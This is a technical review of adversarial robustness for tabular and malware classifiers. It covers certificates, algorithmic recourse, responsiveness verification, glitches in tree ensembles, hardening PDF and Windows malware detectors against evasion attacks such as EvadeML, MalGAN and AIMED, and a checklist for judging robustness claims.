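Some realistic changes should alter the decision, as when an applicant loses her job. In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) count a perturbation as valid only if it leaves the true answer unchanged, and they use a causal graph to identify such perturbations. For example, a model might predict whether a patient has an infection from her temperature, the medicines she takes and her recent contacts. The infection causes the fever, and a medicine can lower the fever without curing the infection, so the prediction should stay the same after she takes it. Contact with an infected person is a cause of the infection, so a change in her contacts should affect the prediction. On this definition, an attacker may alter the effects of the outcome, or other causes of those effects, but not the causes of the outcome.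 Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal relations are given, though they also test their model where that assumption fails.

A norm ball doesn't distinguish changes that should alter the prediction from changes that shouldn't. Suppose a clinic diagnoses diabetes at a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or above, and a patient's true value is 122. If the certificate covers changes of up to 10 mg/dL, the model must give the same answer at 122 and 128. The correct answers differ, so a valid certificate proves that the model is wrong at one of these values.

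A model that ignores glucose can then have higher certified accuracy than one that applies the clinic's rule exactly. Suppose 920 of 1,000 patients are below the threshold, and 100 of the 1,000 are within 10 mg/dL of it on either side. The model that applies the rule is right about everyone, but a verifier can certify its predictions only for the 900 patients who are farther away, so its certified accuracy is 90%. A model that never diagnoses diabetes has a certified accuracy of 92%. Balanced certified accuracy would reveal the problem in this extreme case, but not in a model that responds too weakly to glucose.

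The measurement error remains. A reading of 122 may come from a patient whose true value is 128, and no model can be right about both values from the reading alone. Some rows should fail certification, and a failed certificate is a reasonable trigger for repeating the test.

This objection comes from work on images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier of handwritten digits that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It is very robust to small changes, because few of them alter the rounded image. But two images that a person reads as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after rounding. A lender who sorts debts into a few wide bands will likewise get large radii for most borrowers, and the model won't respond to repayments that leave a borrower in the same band.

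*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance adversarial example as an altered input, within the radius, whose true label changes while the model's prediction does not. To make one from an image of a digit, the paper's program searches the training images of other digits for the closest match after small shifts and rotations, then moves the original toward it. The researchers asked people to label the results and counted an attack as successful if more than 70% agreed on a new label.

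| Images (100 per attack, L-infinity) | People read a different digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Radius 0.3, made by hand | 26% |
| Radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Radius 0.4, made by hand | 88% |

One tested model had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The certificate was valid throughout, proving that the model kept its answer on images that had become a different digit.

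A better distance is hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always puts inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, you could classify a new input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

The images are an extreme case, since a radius of 0.4 lets every pixel move by 40% of its range. Tables have radii of that size too, but most have no equivalent of the human readers. Chen and colleagues' robust breast-cancer model had an average r* of 0.400, or three whole steps on each tissue score. A certificate at that radius would guarantee that a patient who scores 3 on everything gets the same diagnosis as one who scores 6 on everything. A pathologist should decide whether that is desirable before anyone presents the larger radius as an improvement.

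### What robustness does to a refused applicant

A borrower who repays a debt should be able to gain approval. Researchers use the term "recourse" for the set of changes that would reverse an unfavourable decision. For a refused applicant, a certificate proves that no change within the ball would lead to approval. The lender wants this guarantee to cover forged payslips but not repaid loans.

*On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (2023) measures the conflict between robustness and recourse on tables such as Adult. For neural networks trained to resist perturbations, the cost of recourse rose with the training radius on all the datasets and was always higher than for ordinary networks. The search for recourse also found fewer changes that worked. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) attributes the extra cost to the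 fixed radius, and reports that an adaptive form of training avoids it. It also points out that on tables it often isn't obvious which changes are attacks and which are genuine improvements. An adaptive radius can't settle that, because forging a payslip and earning more can produce the same row.

Small errors also matter for recourse. Suppose a model approves applicants with debts of at most 20,000 euros, and a refused applicant owes 23,000. The cheapest advice is to repay 3,000, but this leaves her exactly at the threshold, where 50 euros of interest would reverse the approval. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* proves that minimum-cost advice has this weakness in general, even when the uncertainty about the person's features is arbitrarily small. The lender could instead advise her to repay 4,000, which would reduce her debt to 19,000, and certify that the model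 would approve her with any debt from 18,000 to 20,000. A certificate around her present row would guarantee that she is still refused after small changes in her debt.

### Responsiveness verification

*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) checks directly whether a person's feasible actions can change a prediction. The user describes the actions, including limits such as "this count can only rise" and rules that link columns. The user also describes their downstream effects, which may be random. An action a with a downstream effect e turns the row x into x + a + e. The model's responsiveness at x is the probability that a randomly chosen feasible action leads to a target prediction, such as approval.

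The applicant in the previous section had 42 combinations of closed cards, months of waiting and a better address. If she is 12 points short of approval, 14 of them gain her enough points, so the responsiveness is 33%. If she is 19 points short, only one does, and the responsiveness is 2.4%. If she is 20 points short, none does, so the responsiveness is 0 and she cannot reverse the refusal with these actions. A lender who regards the actions as tricks wants low responsiveness, but if they reflect real improvement, a responsiveness of 0 is a defect in the model.

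With many columns, the program samples actions instead of listing them, and it needs only the model's predictions. If a share τ of the actions worked, the chance that n random ones would all fail is (1 − τ)ⁿ. To conclude with an error rate of α that fewer than a share τ work, the user therefore needs

n > log α / log(1 − τ)

failures and no success. For α = 5% this is 29 samples at τ = 10% and 299 at τ = 1%. A single success shows that the prediction isn't fixed. An unbroken run of failures doesn't show that it is, since one rare action may still work. That makes the method weaker than a certificate, and the figure also depends on treating all actions as equally likely.

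Cheon and colleagues first tested the sampling on German credit data, with 1,000 applicants and a boosted-tree model. Only 9 of the 36 encoded columns can change by an applicant's own action. Age isn't one of them, but it rises by a year when an applicant stays another year at the same address. All the columns are discrete, so the researchers could list every reachable row and compute the true responsiveness. With 30 samples per applicant, the average error was 4.4%. The test detected 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions and raised false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

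The recidivism study uses data on 29,400 people released from prison in New York State to predict whether someone will be rearrested within three years. The researchers let the number of past arrests fall to zero, with the linked counts of felonies falling too, and let participation in prison programmes rise. Nobody can erase past arrests, so this tests what the model relies on, not what a person can do. The paper reports that 17.3% of the people predicted to reoffend would get that prediction even with a clean record. But its count of 5,084 people is 17.3% of everyone in the data, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher. When the researchers let individual fixed columns change, age at release and drug abuse made the most difference.

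A norm-ball certificate would not reveal this problem, because the fixed predictions are extremely stable. Each would count toward certified accuracy if the person was in fact rearrested.

In the transplant study, the correct prediction should change in a known direction, with predicted survival falling when a patient gets cancer. Since 2018, the United Kingdom has matched livers to patients with a score that includes predicted survival without a transplant. The score uses separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, and earlier researchers had found that predicted survival could rise when a patient gets cancer. Cheon and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients without cancer, then gave each of them cancer under three versions of the downstream effects: none, random variation in laboratory values, and causal effects such as kidney problems and hospital admission. They flagged a patient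 if predicted survival failed to fall under any version. This flagged 99.9% of patients under 39, 12% of those aged 40 to 59 and 74% of those over 60.

The exact rates may be unreliable because the paper reports 30 samples per patient at a threshold of 1%, where its formula requires at least 299. The underlying fault doesn't depend on these rates, since earlier researchers had already found it in the score.

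Testing several versions of the downstream effects is also a good way to handle doubts about a causal model. To find people who cannot change a refusal, Cheon and colleagues recommend flagging a prediction if it is unresponsive under any plausible version. To show that a model resists gaming, they require the test to pass under every version.

Their study of bot detection on Twitter shows how much the links between columns matter. One link was the rule that an inactive account must have no tweets. They trained 901 models and chose the best one under each of four procedures. They measured quality by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

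| Procedure | Bot predictions reported as gameable | Actually gameable | Quality on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Use only columns that can't change | 0% | 0% | 0.570 |
| Replace the reachable rows with a simpler, convex set | 0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Use the exact reachable rows | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

With the convex set, the researchers would have deployed a model that looked immune but let more than half of the bots escape. A proof can't go wrong this way, since extra rows can only cause false alarms. But responsiveness is the share of actions that work, and the extra rows in the larger set probably pushed it below the 5% threshold.

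### Glitches

Another approach allows the output to change and looks for reversals. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of university admissions with a cut-off grade. Two students on either side of the cut-off get different decisions however close their grades are, and a robustness check counts this as a violation. A model would be behaving anomalously, however, if it rejected students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepted one with 8.65.

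A glitch is a set of three rows, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in only one column, with x between the other two. The output at x must be above both of its neighbours or below both. The magnitude of the glitch is

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (distance between x⁻ and x⁺).

If "accept" is 1 and "reject" is 0, the example has a magnitude of 1/0.1, or 10. A model whose output never falls as a column's value increases has no glitches in that column, however steep its cut-offs.

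Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches in tree ensembles is NP-complete, the same class as exact verification, even with trees of depth 4. Their program, Vikriti, makes three copies of the usual solver variables, one for each row. It handled ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half and found glitches in almost every model they tried. In a boosted-tree model for breast cancer, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then jumped back within a tiny range of one cell-shape measurement. Three oncologists independently confirmed the anomaly.

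To compare glitches with robustness violations, the researchers took a model for ijcnn1, another dataset that Chen and colleagues used, and ran that group's verifier around 2,200 test rows. It found 258 violations. In 35 of them, the training rows inside the ball had different labels, so a change of prediction was to be expected. In 137, the training rows all had the same label, and in 86 there were too few training rows to judge. The program found 34 glitches near the same test rows.

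For other models the paper lists far more expected violations, which the researchers take as evidence that robustness checks grossly overstate the number of anomalies. Some of these counts are hard to believe. For what appears to be the diabetes data, 349 of 352 violations at radius 0.004 count as expected. If the columns run from 0 to 1, a ball that small contains only women who match the one at its center in age and number of pregnancies and whose glucose reading is within 0.8 mg/dL of hers. The data cover 768 women, so hardly any ball can contain two with different diagnoses. The ijcnn1 figures are more plausible, and only 14% of those violations were expected.

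A glitch isn't always an error. A loan subsidised only for incomes within a narrow band should produce this pattern, and someone who knows the rule has to recognise it. The search also covers all possible rows unless the user restricts it, so the other columns may hold values that no patient has. Linked columns are a problem too, because the definition holds every other column fixed. If a loan model takes income, debt and their ratio as inputs, at most one of the three rows in an income glitch can have the correct ratio. The search needs the formula for the ratio as an extra condition, and the ratio has to change with income.

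## Whether hardening in feature space holds against real attacks

In the loan examples, the columns recorded facts about a person directly. A malware detector instead takes in numbers that another program calculates from a file, and an attacker changes those numbers indirectly, by editing the file. Researchers call the set of possible files the problem space and the rows of numbers the feature space. Norm balls are usually defined in feature space, and most adversarial hardening, which trains a model on rows altered by an attack, happens there too. Experiments are needed to show whether this training still helps when the attacker edits real files.

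Let φ be the program that turns a file z into a row φ(z). An attacker chooses a change T that leaves the file working, so the detector receives φ(T(z)). The realistic set around φ(z) contains every row that such changes can produce. A certificate covers an attack only if φ(T(z)) lies inside the perturbation set.

### Why distance between rows is a poor guide to files

Many rows near a given row correspond to no file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of adding an object to a PDF. This makes the file larger, so there may be no way to produce a row with the new object and a smaller file size. Linked columns cause the same problem in network traffic, where total bytes equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection.

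Writing such rules down doesn't solve the problem, because φ can't be inverted. A row may obey every rule an expert can list and still not be the feature vector of any program that runs.

A working program can also be far from the original in feature space. Suppose a detector records the share of a file's bytes that take each of the 256 possible values. A developer adds 100,000 bytes of help text to a 100,000-byte program. If a fifth of the original bytes were zeros and the help text has none, the share of zeros falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but the program behaves exactly as before. Changing a single byte of the original moves two of the shares by 0.00001 each and may make the program crash, yet the result is closer to the original in any norm than the version with the help text.

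### Four PDF detectors

In a 2019 USENIX Security paper, Tong and colleagues tested four detectors of malicious PDF files, all of them support vector machines with curved decision boundaries.

SL2013 and Hidost use a file's structure. Each column records whether the file contains a certain structural path, a chain of references from the root of the document to one of its objects. Hidost, a later version, merges paths with the same meaning, which cuts the columns from 6,087 to 961. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses a file's content and metadata, such as its size, author field and counts of certain keywords. One version uses 135 real-valued columns, and the other records only whether each of those values is zero.

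The real attack in these tests was EvadeML, an existing research program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each altered copy in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, to check that the file still does harm. It needs only the detector's scores. The researchers attacked 100 malicious test files and measured the share for which EvadeML failed to find a harmful version that the detector would accept.

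They hardened the detectors by iterative retraining. The defender attacks malicious training examples, adds the successful rows to the training data, trains again, and repeats this until the attack finds nothing new or a set number of rounds has passed. One group of models trained against EvadeML itself, starting from 40 files. Another trained against a purely numerical attack, which looks for the row x that minimises

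f(x) + λ × (squared L2 distance from x to the original row),

where f is the detector's score and a lower score looks more harmless. For columns of zeros and ones, the squared distance is simply the number of changed columns. With λ = 0.005, the search therefore flips a column only if this lowers the score by more than 0.005. The attack has no fixed radius, so it can move a long way if each step pays.

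| Detector | Columns | No hardening | Hardened against the numerical attack | Hardened against EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 6,087 binary | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 961 binary | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate (content) | 135 real-valued | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate (content) | 135 binary | 100% | 100% | not needed |

The numerical attack was a good substitute for EvadeML on the content-based detectors but a poor one on the structure-based detectors. With 100 test files, the difference between 96% and 100% could easily be chance, but the gaps of 34 and 28 points on SL2013 and Hidost are too large to be chance. The number of columns doesn't explain the pattern, since Hidost has about a sixth as many columns as SL2013 and was easier to evade before hardening.

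The binary version of PDFRate needed no hardening, although the real-valued version, with the same 135 features, let 98 of the 100 files through. Tong and colleagues call this one of their great surprises. Here the binary encoding alone protected the detector as well as numerical hardening did, probably because a binary column ignores most of what an attacker can adjust. For example, increasing a keyword's count from 4 to 40 changes the real-valued row but not the binary one.

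Numerical hardening also weakened detection on unaltered files. The area under the curve stayed near 99% or above for all the detectors, but they caught fewer malicious files at the very low false-alarm rates that a mail filter needs. For Hidost, the drop in detection was significant at false-alarm rates below 1%.

### Holding conserved features fixed

Tong and colleagues then repaired the numerical attack. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the file's malicious behaviour. One example is the structural path to a script that runs when the document opens. They used an automatic procedure to find the conserved features, which number 8 in SL2013, 7 in Hidost and 4 in the binary PDFRate. The new attack solves the same minimisation but must leave these features at their original values.

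The researchers also tried a smaller set that contained only the features related to JavaScript, which an expert would probably pick first.

| Detector | Numerical attack, nothing fixed | Conserved features fixed | Only JavaScript features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 62% | 87% | 100% |
| Hidost | 70% | 100% | 53% |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Holding a few of the thousands of columns fixed closed most of the gap to the models hardened against EvadeML. It also reduced the losses on unaltered files.

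A more restricted attack produces a stronger model because it changes what the model learns in training. For a fixed model, forbidding some changes can only make the attacker's job harder, and it can't make the model itself safer. But when the attack used in training is free to delete the path to the malicious script, the training data fills up with rows that have no script and are labeled "malicious". The model then learns to give less weight to the script, which is the one thing a real attacker has to keep, and more weight to incidental features.

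But the result depends heavily on which columns are fixed. On Hidost, fixing only the JavaScript features gave 53%, which is worse than fixing nothing. On SL2013, fixing only those features did better than fixing the full list. Tong and colleagues leave open how sensitive the method is to small changes in the set, and they define conserved features only for binary columns.

Ordinary statistical methods don't identify these features. The researchers trained a linear model on SL2013 that could use at most 8 columns. Three of the columns it used were conserved, and the model was easy to evade. A column can separate malicious from harmless files very well because malware authors are lazy and, for example, leave the author field empty, which an attacker can easily fill in. Conserved features may be common in both kinds of file.

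For the same reason, the conserved features make a poor detector on their own. A version of SL2013 that used only its 8 conserved features withstood every EvadeML attack, but at a false-alarm rate of 4% it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Hardening against EvadeML reached at least 96% on every detector that needed it, but the test used the same attack as the training. Tong and colleagues then ran five other attacks against the hardened models.

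MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, almost completely evaded the models hardened against EvadeML, whose robustness was 0% in most cases. The models hardened numerically with conserved features fixed had 100% robustness on all three binary detectors. This isn't strictly a test on real files, because nobody built the PDFs. The researchers count the attack as realizable because it only adds features, which someone could do by adding objects to the file.

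Two versions of an attack called Mimicry make a malicious PDF resemble a harmless one. The stronger version largely evaded the real-valued PDFRate model trained against EvadeML, while numerically hardened models remained robust. The researchers also wrote an attack that exploited a fault in the program that computes PDFRate's features. Under this attack, the detector using only conserved features fell to 0%, and the real-valued model hardened against EvadeML fell to 30%. Both numerically hardened versions stayed at 100%, and the binary version with conserved features fixed was at 98%.

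The last of these results is the most striking because the model resisted an attack that altered columns the training had treated as unchangeable. Hardening can therefore protect against changes outside the set used in training, though this isn't guaranteed. A certificate covers only changes inside its set, so one that assumed those 4 columns stay fixed would have been valid but would not have applied to any of the attacked files.

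The fifth attack, Reverse Mimicry, inserts malicious code into a harmless PDF. Earlier researchers had made 500 such files, and 376 still showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox. Those 376 evaded most of the models hardened against EvadeML and some of the detectors that used only conserved features. Numerical hardening with fixed features did better, by nearly 20 points on Hidost, but didn't stop the attack entirely. SL2013 and Hidost read only the most common structural paths, and these files carry their script in a path that neither detector reads.

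A certificate can guarantee that this attack succeeds. Suppose a detector correctly labels the original PDF harmless, and a verifier certifies that label for any change to at most 5 columns. If the malicious version differs from the original in only 3 of the columns the detector reads, the certificate covers it and proves that the detector will call a malicious file harmless. A larger certified radius around harmless files makes this problem worse. The robust digit classifier failed in a similar way when it kept its answer on images that had become another digit.

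### Text, botnet traffic and malware

Tong and colleagues studied one kind of file and one kind of model. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in three fields with seven datasets. In each field, they hardened models against a realistic attack and against at least one unrealistic attack that takes less compute, using the same number of examples for each.

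For text, the realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms, and the attack that takes less compute was DeepWordBug, which misspells words. A language checker caught 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug sentences and 7.3% of those from TextFooler. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which keeps related traffic columns consistent, and the one that takes less compute was PGD, the gradient attack from image research. All of the FENCE rows obeyed the known rules of the data, and none of the PGD rows did. FENCE still changes the features rather than the traffic itself, but its designers constrain it so that someone could turn each altered row back into real traffic.

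For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters the program file itself and checks in a sandbox that it still works. The researchers compared it with PGD and with two versions of MOEVA, the evolutionary search over altered rows. Only one version followed the rules they had written for the features.

The table shows accuracy against the realistic attack in each field, TextFooler for text.

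| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hardened on the cheap attack | Hardened on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Tweet Offensive | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| AG News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

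Hardening with unrealistic attacks worked as well as hardening with realistic ones on all three botnet datasets. On text it gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that realistic attacks gave, and on malware practically none. Hardening malware detectors with MOEVA didn't help either. The version that obeyed the column rules left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below the unhardened model, even though every row it produced passed the same rule check as the real programs. Column rules can therefore exclude impossible rows without leading a search to the rows that real programs produce.

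The botnet results look better than they are because the attacks altered only botnet traffic, so a model that labelled all traffic as botnet would also score 100% robust accuracy. The ordinary Rbot model had an area under the curve of 63.5%, where 50% is guessing. Hardening with PGD left that unchanged, and hardening with FENCE lowered it to 59.6%. On Virut, FENCE hardening lowered the area under the curve from 80.0% to 71.9%. The 100% may not be exact, since the paper gives lower robust accuracies outside its table, such as 99.7%.

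The malware figure of 95.2% has a different weakness, because the researchers hardened and tested the model on the same attack, AIMED, and had no second attack on malware files for comparison. Tong and colleagues' models reached similar scores against EvadeML and then fell to 0% against MalGAN. On text, the protection did carry over to a second realistic attack. Training on TextFooler raised accuracy against PWWS from 18.5% to 45.0% on the offensive tweets. But both attacks swap synonyms, so they are much more alike than EvadeML and MalGAN.

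### Whether more cheap examples would help

Unrealistic attacks are appealing because they usually run faster than realistic ones. On malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example and AIMED took 45.3, so 1,500 examples take about 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. MOEVA took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED, and still didn't work. The differences were smaller in the other fields, where DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds and TextFooler 0.7, and PGD took 0.12 and FENCE 0.95. Realistic attacks also take engineers time to build, and those on malware must be run on an isolated machine to prevent infection.

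Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on more examples from low-compute attacks did not make up for their weakness, which suggests that these examples are not merely weaker. When they raised the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, accuracy against AIMED stayed flat for all three low-compute attacks. On text, they trained for 20 rounds instead of 5, and the models never reached the level that 5 rounds of training with TextFooler had given.

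They conclude that unrealistic examples that bring no improvement at a small scale never will, however much computing is used. The experiments support this only for four times as many examples of the same kind, and don't show what a low-compute attack with much larger changes would have done. In the PDF study, the numerical attack had no radius and continued as long as each change lowered the score, and training repeated until the attack found no new successes. The malware study used one set of examples and retrained the model once. PGD can't attack that study's random forest directly because a forest has no gradient, so the researchers computed the examples on a separate neural network. Any of these differences could explain why numerical hardening helped the PDF detectors at least partly and did nothing for the Windows one.

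### Direction and size

To explain their results, the researchers compared the changes that the two kinds of attack made to the same example. Cosine similarity measures whether the changes point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For size they used a ratio they call aggressiveness:

(distance from the original to the altered example) / (distance from the original to the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the other class).

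| Dataset | Similarity of direction | Size, cheap attack | Size, realistic attack | Did cheap hardening work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partly |
| Tweet Offensive | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partly |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | No |

On the botnet data, both attacks also made their largest change to the same column, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, PGD changed nearly all of the 24,222 columns by tiny amounts, and MOEVA changed only the byte frequencies. AIMED changed 266 columns in every program and 350 in more than half of the programs. Many of these columns record the system functions that a program imports.

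The paper concludes that unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate, help if they point in the same direction as realistic ones, are similar in size and alter the same columns. This explains the malware result well, but it fits the other results less closely. The two kinds of attack agreed in direction about as closely on text as on Neris, yet hardening with unrealistic examples worked far better on Neris. On Neris and Virut, the sizes differ by a factor of four, which the paper still describes as similar. The text figures also come from the model's last internal layer rather than the input. Any successful attack moves an example toward the other class in that layer, so high similarity there is almost guaranteed. The paper explains the text result better by pointing out that TextFooler's examples are more spread out. Among the positive film reviews, their measured spread was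 72% higher than that of DeepWordBug's examples.

The explanation fits the results it came from, but those results cover only three fields, so it is still a hypothesis. A defender with a few dozen real attacks can use it without trusting it, by measuring the attacks' direction and size before deciding how to train.

### Why a ball can't reach the altered malware

The size ratio implies a limit on certificates that the paper doesn't mention. Let d be the L2 distance from a malicious program's row to the nearest harmless program that the model labels correctly. Every valid L2 certificate has a radius below d, because a ball of radius d or more would contain that harmless program, which the model labels differently. If a working altered version of the malware has a ratio above 1, it lies beyond d, so no valid ball around the original can contain it, even if the model easily detects the altered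 version.

The average ratio for AIMED was 42, which is probably not typical. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629 for MOEVA, whose mean is 0.02, and of 0 for AIMED. MOEVA's ratios are non-negative, so they cannot have that spread, and the paper almost certainly swapped the two entries. A few extreme files would then account for much of the 42. But AIMED's changes are clearly not small, and a limit on the number of changed columns works no better than a radius. Every program had at least 266 columns changed, so a certificate for 265 changed columns would not cover any of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd's certificates, by comparison, had medians of 3 and 4 columns on their tables.

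The botnet ratios are all below 1, with averages between 0.09 and 0.54, so a ball could in principle contain most of those attacks without containing normal traffic. Botnet detection is the only one of the three fields where a norm ball plausibly describes what the attacker does, and it is also where hardening against PGD worked.

For malware, a set can be wide in the columns that real attacks change a lot and still contain no row that should have another label, if other columns are held fixed. AIMED never changes which libraries a program imports, so a box could have wide intervals for the byte frequencies and zero width for the library columns. Harmless programs that import other libraries would then fall outside it. Conserved features can be held fixed in the same way for PDFs. But the library columns are fixed only because AIMED leaves them unchanged, and an attacker with a different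 tool may be able to change them.

### What the 2025 benchmark and review add

The detectors in these experiments are old, and the support vector machines date from the 2010s. Newer work has tested more recent models, but mostly on table values rather than real objects. *TabAttackBench* ran five attacks designed for images against four models, two of them transformers, on 11 tables. Its attacks change the numbers directly, so it doesn't test the step from rows to files. It does measure how unusual the altered rows look, counting a row as an outlier if its distance, adjusted for the usual correlations between columns, exceeds a statistical threshold.

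The three attacks that limit the largest change in any column, one of them PGD, were the most successful. At their standard budget of 0.3 on scaled columns, all or nearly all of their altered rows were outliers on Adult and COMPAS. DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route across the decision boundary, produced outliers in 20% to 46% of cases on Adult and 22% to 51% on COMPAS. Hardening a model with PGD at this budget therefore means training it mainly on rows that resemble nobody in the data. The malware and botnet results show that such training can be useless or fully effective, so you can't tell from the outlier rate alone whether it will work.

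The same benchmark shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. BIM, a simpler relative of PGD, fooled one of the transformers on every row of the MiniBooNE physics data at a moderate budget but on only about 40% at the largest. The model can't be more robust at the larger budget, because the larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one. The attack was overshooting, and the drop disappeared with smaller and more numerous steps. Scores for hardened models could mislead in the same way, because they also depend on attacks failing to find adversarial examples.

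In their 2025 review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 considered whether the altered rows were feasible. Only 28 kept related columns consistent, and 13 handled fixed columns, valid values and relations together. Thirty-four studies still used norms in the attack's objective. Only 19 tested their attack against a defence, and 18 of those used adversarial training or a variant of it. The review mentions one group that objects to judging an altered row by its features at all, because a change may look large in the features and be invisible in the original object.

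The review excluded attacks that operate before feature extraction, such as EvadeML and AIMED, so it doesn't show how often hardened models are tested against real files. It also excluded papers mainly about defence, so the absence of certificates from its list of defences doesn't show how much work exists on them.

Other evidence from tabular data is mixed. Hardening with uniform balls protected the spam-link detector against attackers who find some features harder to change than others, but the loan model hardened on one gradient attack did much worse against another. TabularBench's attacks, which obey the data's rules, are more realistic than plain PGD, but the malware experiment shows that an input can obey the rules without coming from a real program.

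### From hardened detectors to certified ones

Neither Tong and colleagues nor the 2022 study certified a model, so their robust accuracies are only upper limits, and their experiments don't directly measure how well certified detectors handle altered files. They do show which perturbation sets a malware certificate would need to cover, and these do not include small norm balls.

For the structure-based PDF detectors, as with one-hot columns, a small L-infinity radius would cover no real change to the row. A budget on the number of changed columns makes more sense, with the conserved columns held fixed. But the budget must allow for one new object adding several structural paths at once.

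Certifying a detector against some attacks doesn't require a limit on the number of changes. MalGAN, for example, only adds features to a file. If a detector's score can never fall when a column goes from 0 to 1, a file that it labels malicious keeps that label after any number of additions. A weighted sum has this property if none of its weights is negative. The certificate then covers rows that differ in thousands of columns, whereas a norm ball that large around a malicious file would include harmless files. However, the detector can't treat any feature as a sign that a file is harmless, which will probably lower its accuracy. The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that delete objects, as EvadeML does, or code hidden where the detector doesn't look.

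A certificate can also cover changes to the file's bytes directly, so that it doesn't depend on the feature extractor. Hammoudeh and Lowd's voting method illustrates how this might work. Suppose a detector cuts a file into 1,000 blocks of 512 bytes, classifies each block separately and lets the blocks vote, with 620 votes for "malicious" and 380 for "harmless". Each altered block can reverse one vote, so the label survives changes to any 119 blocks. Someone who overwrites 50,000 consecutive bytes changes at most 99 blocks, so the certificate holds whatever the new bytes are. It also covers many files that no longer run, which can only cause false alarms.

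The arithmetic holds only if the change overwrites bytes in place. Inserting one byte near the start shifts everything after it by one position, which can alter every block in the file. A file that grows also gains new blocks, each with a vote. A byte-level certificate must therefore specify whether its budget counts only overwritten bytes or also insertions and deletions. Even then it has the same limit as a radius, because the developer who added the help text changed half the file's bytes without affecting what the program does.

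## How to judge a robustness claim about a tabular model

A supplier of credit models might advertise "92% certified accuracy at radius 0.05". A bank considering buying the model can ask six questions about this claim. The supplier's documentation should answer the first three. The next two require someone who knows the bank's applicants, and the last is about how to interpret the percentage.

| Question | What a bad answer looks like |
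|---|---|
| 1. Which rows did the verifier check? | "A sample", with no dates and no count of defaults |
| 2. How far may each column move, in its own units? | One radius for the whole table, with no column ranges |
| 3. Which categories can change? | "All columns can change", for one-hot columns and a radius below 0.5 |
| 4. Which realistic changes does the certificate miss? | "None", or a list of attacks that failed |
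| 5. Whose changes does the perturbation set describe? | "An adversary's", with no distinction between errors, lies and honest changes |
| 6. What did the verifier certify? | "92% of decisions", right or wrong |

### One claim examined

Suppose the supplier answers in full. The model is an ensemble of boosted trees, every column is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and an exact verifier checked the L-infinity ball around each of 1,000 loans made in 2024. Borrowers repaid 950 of these loans and defaulted on 50.

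The test rows include no refused applicants, because a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, but the model will be used on such people too. The bank should also check how many defaults the test includes. With 1,000 rows, chance could move the 92% by about 1.7 points either way, but a figure for only 50 defaults is much less certain. Finally, the bank should ask what the 92% is a share of. The verifier certified 920 of the 945 loans that the model classified correctly, so a supplier who divided by 945 instead of 1,000 could have advertised 97%.

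Converting the radius into units gives the bank a list to compare with the changes it expects.

| Column | Range | Change allowed at 0.05 | Change the bank expects | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 to 200,000 euros | 10,000 euros | Rounding to the nearest 100 euros | Yes |
| Income | 0 to 200,000 euros | 10,000 euros | A claim inflated by 15,000 euros | No |
| Existing loans | 0 to 8 | 0.4 of a loan | One loan missing from the register | No |
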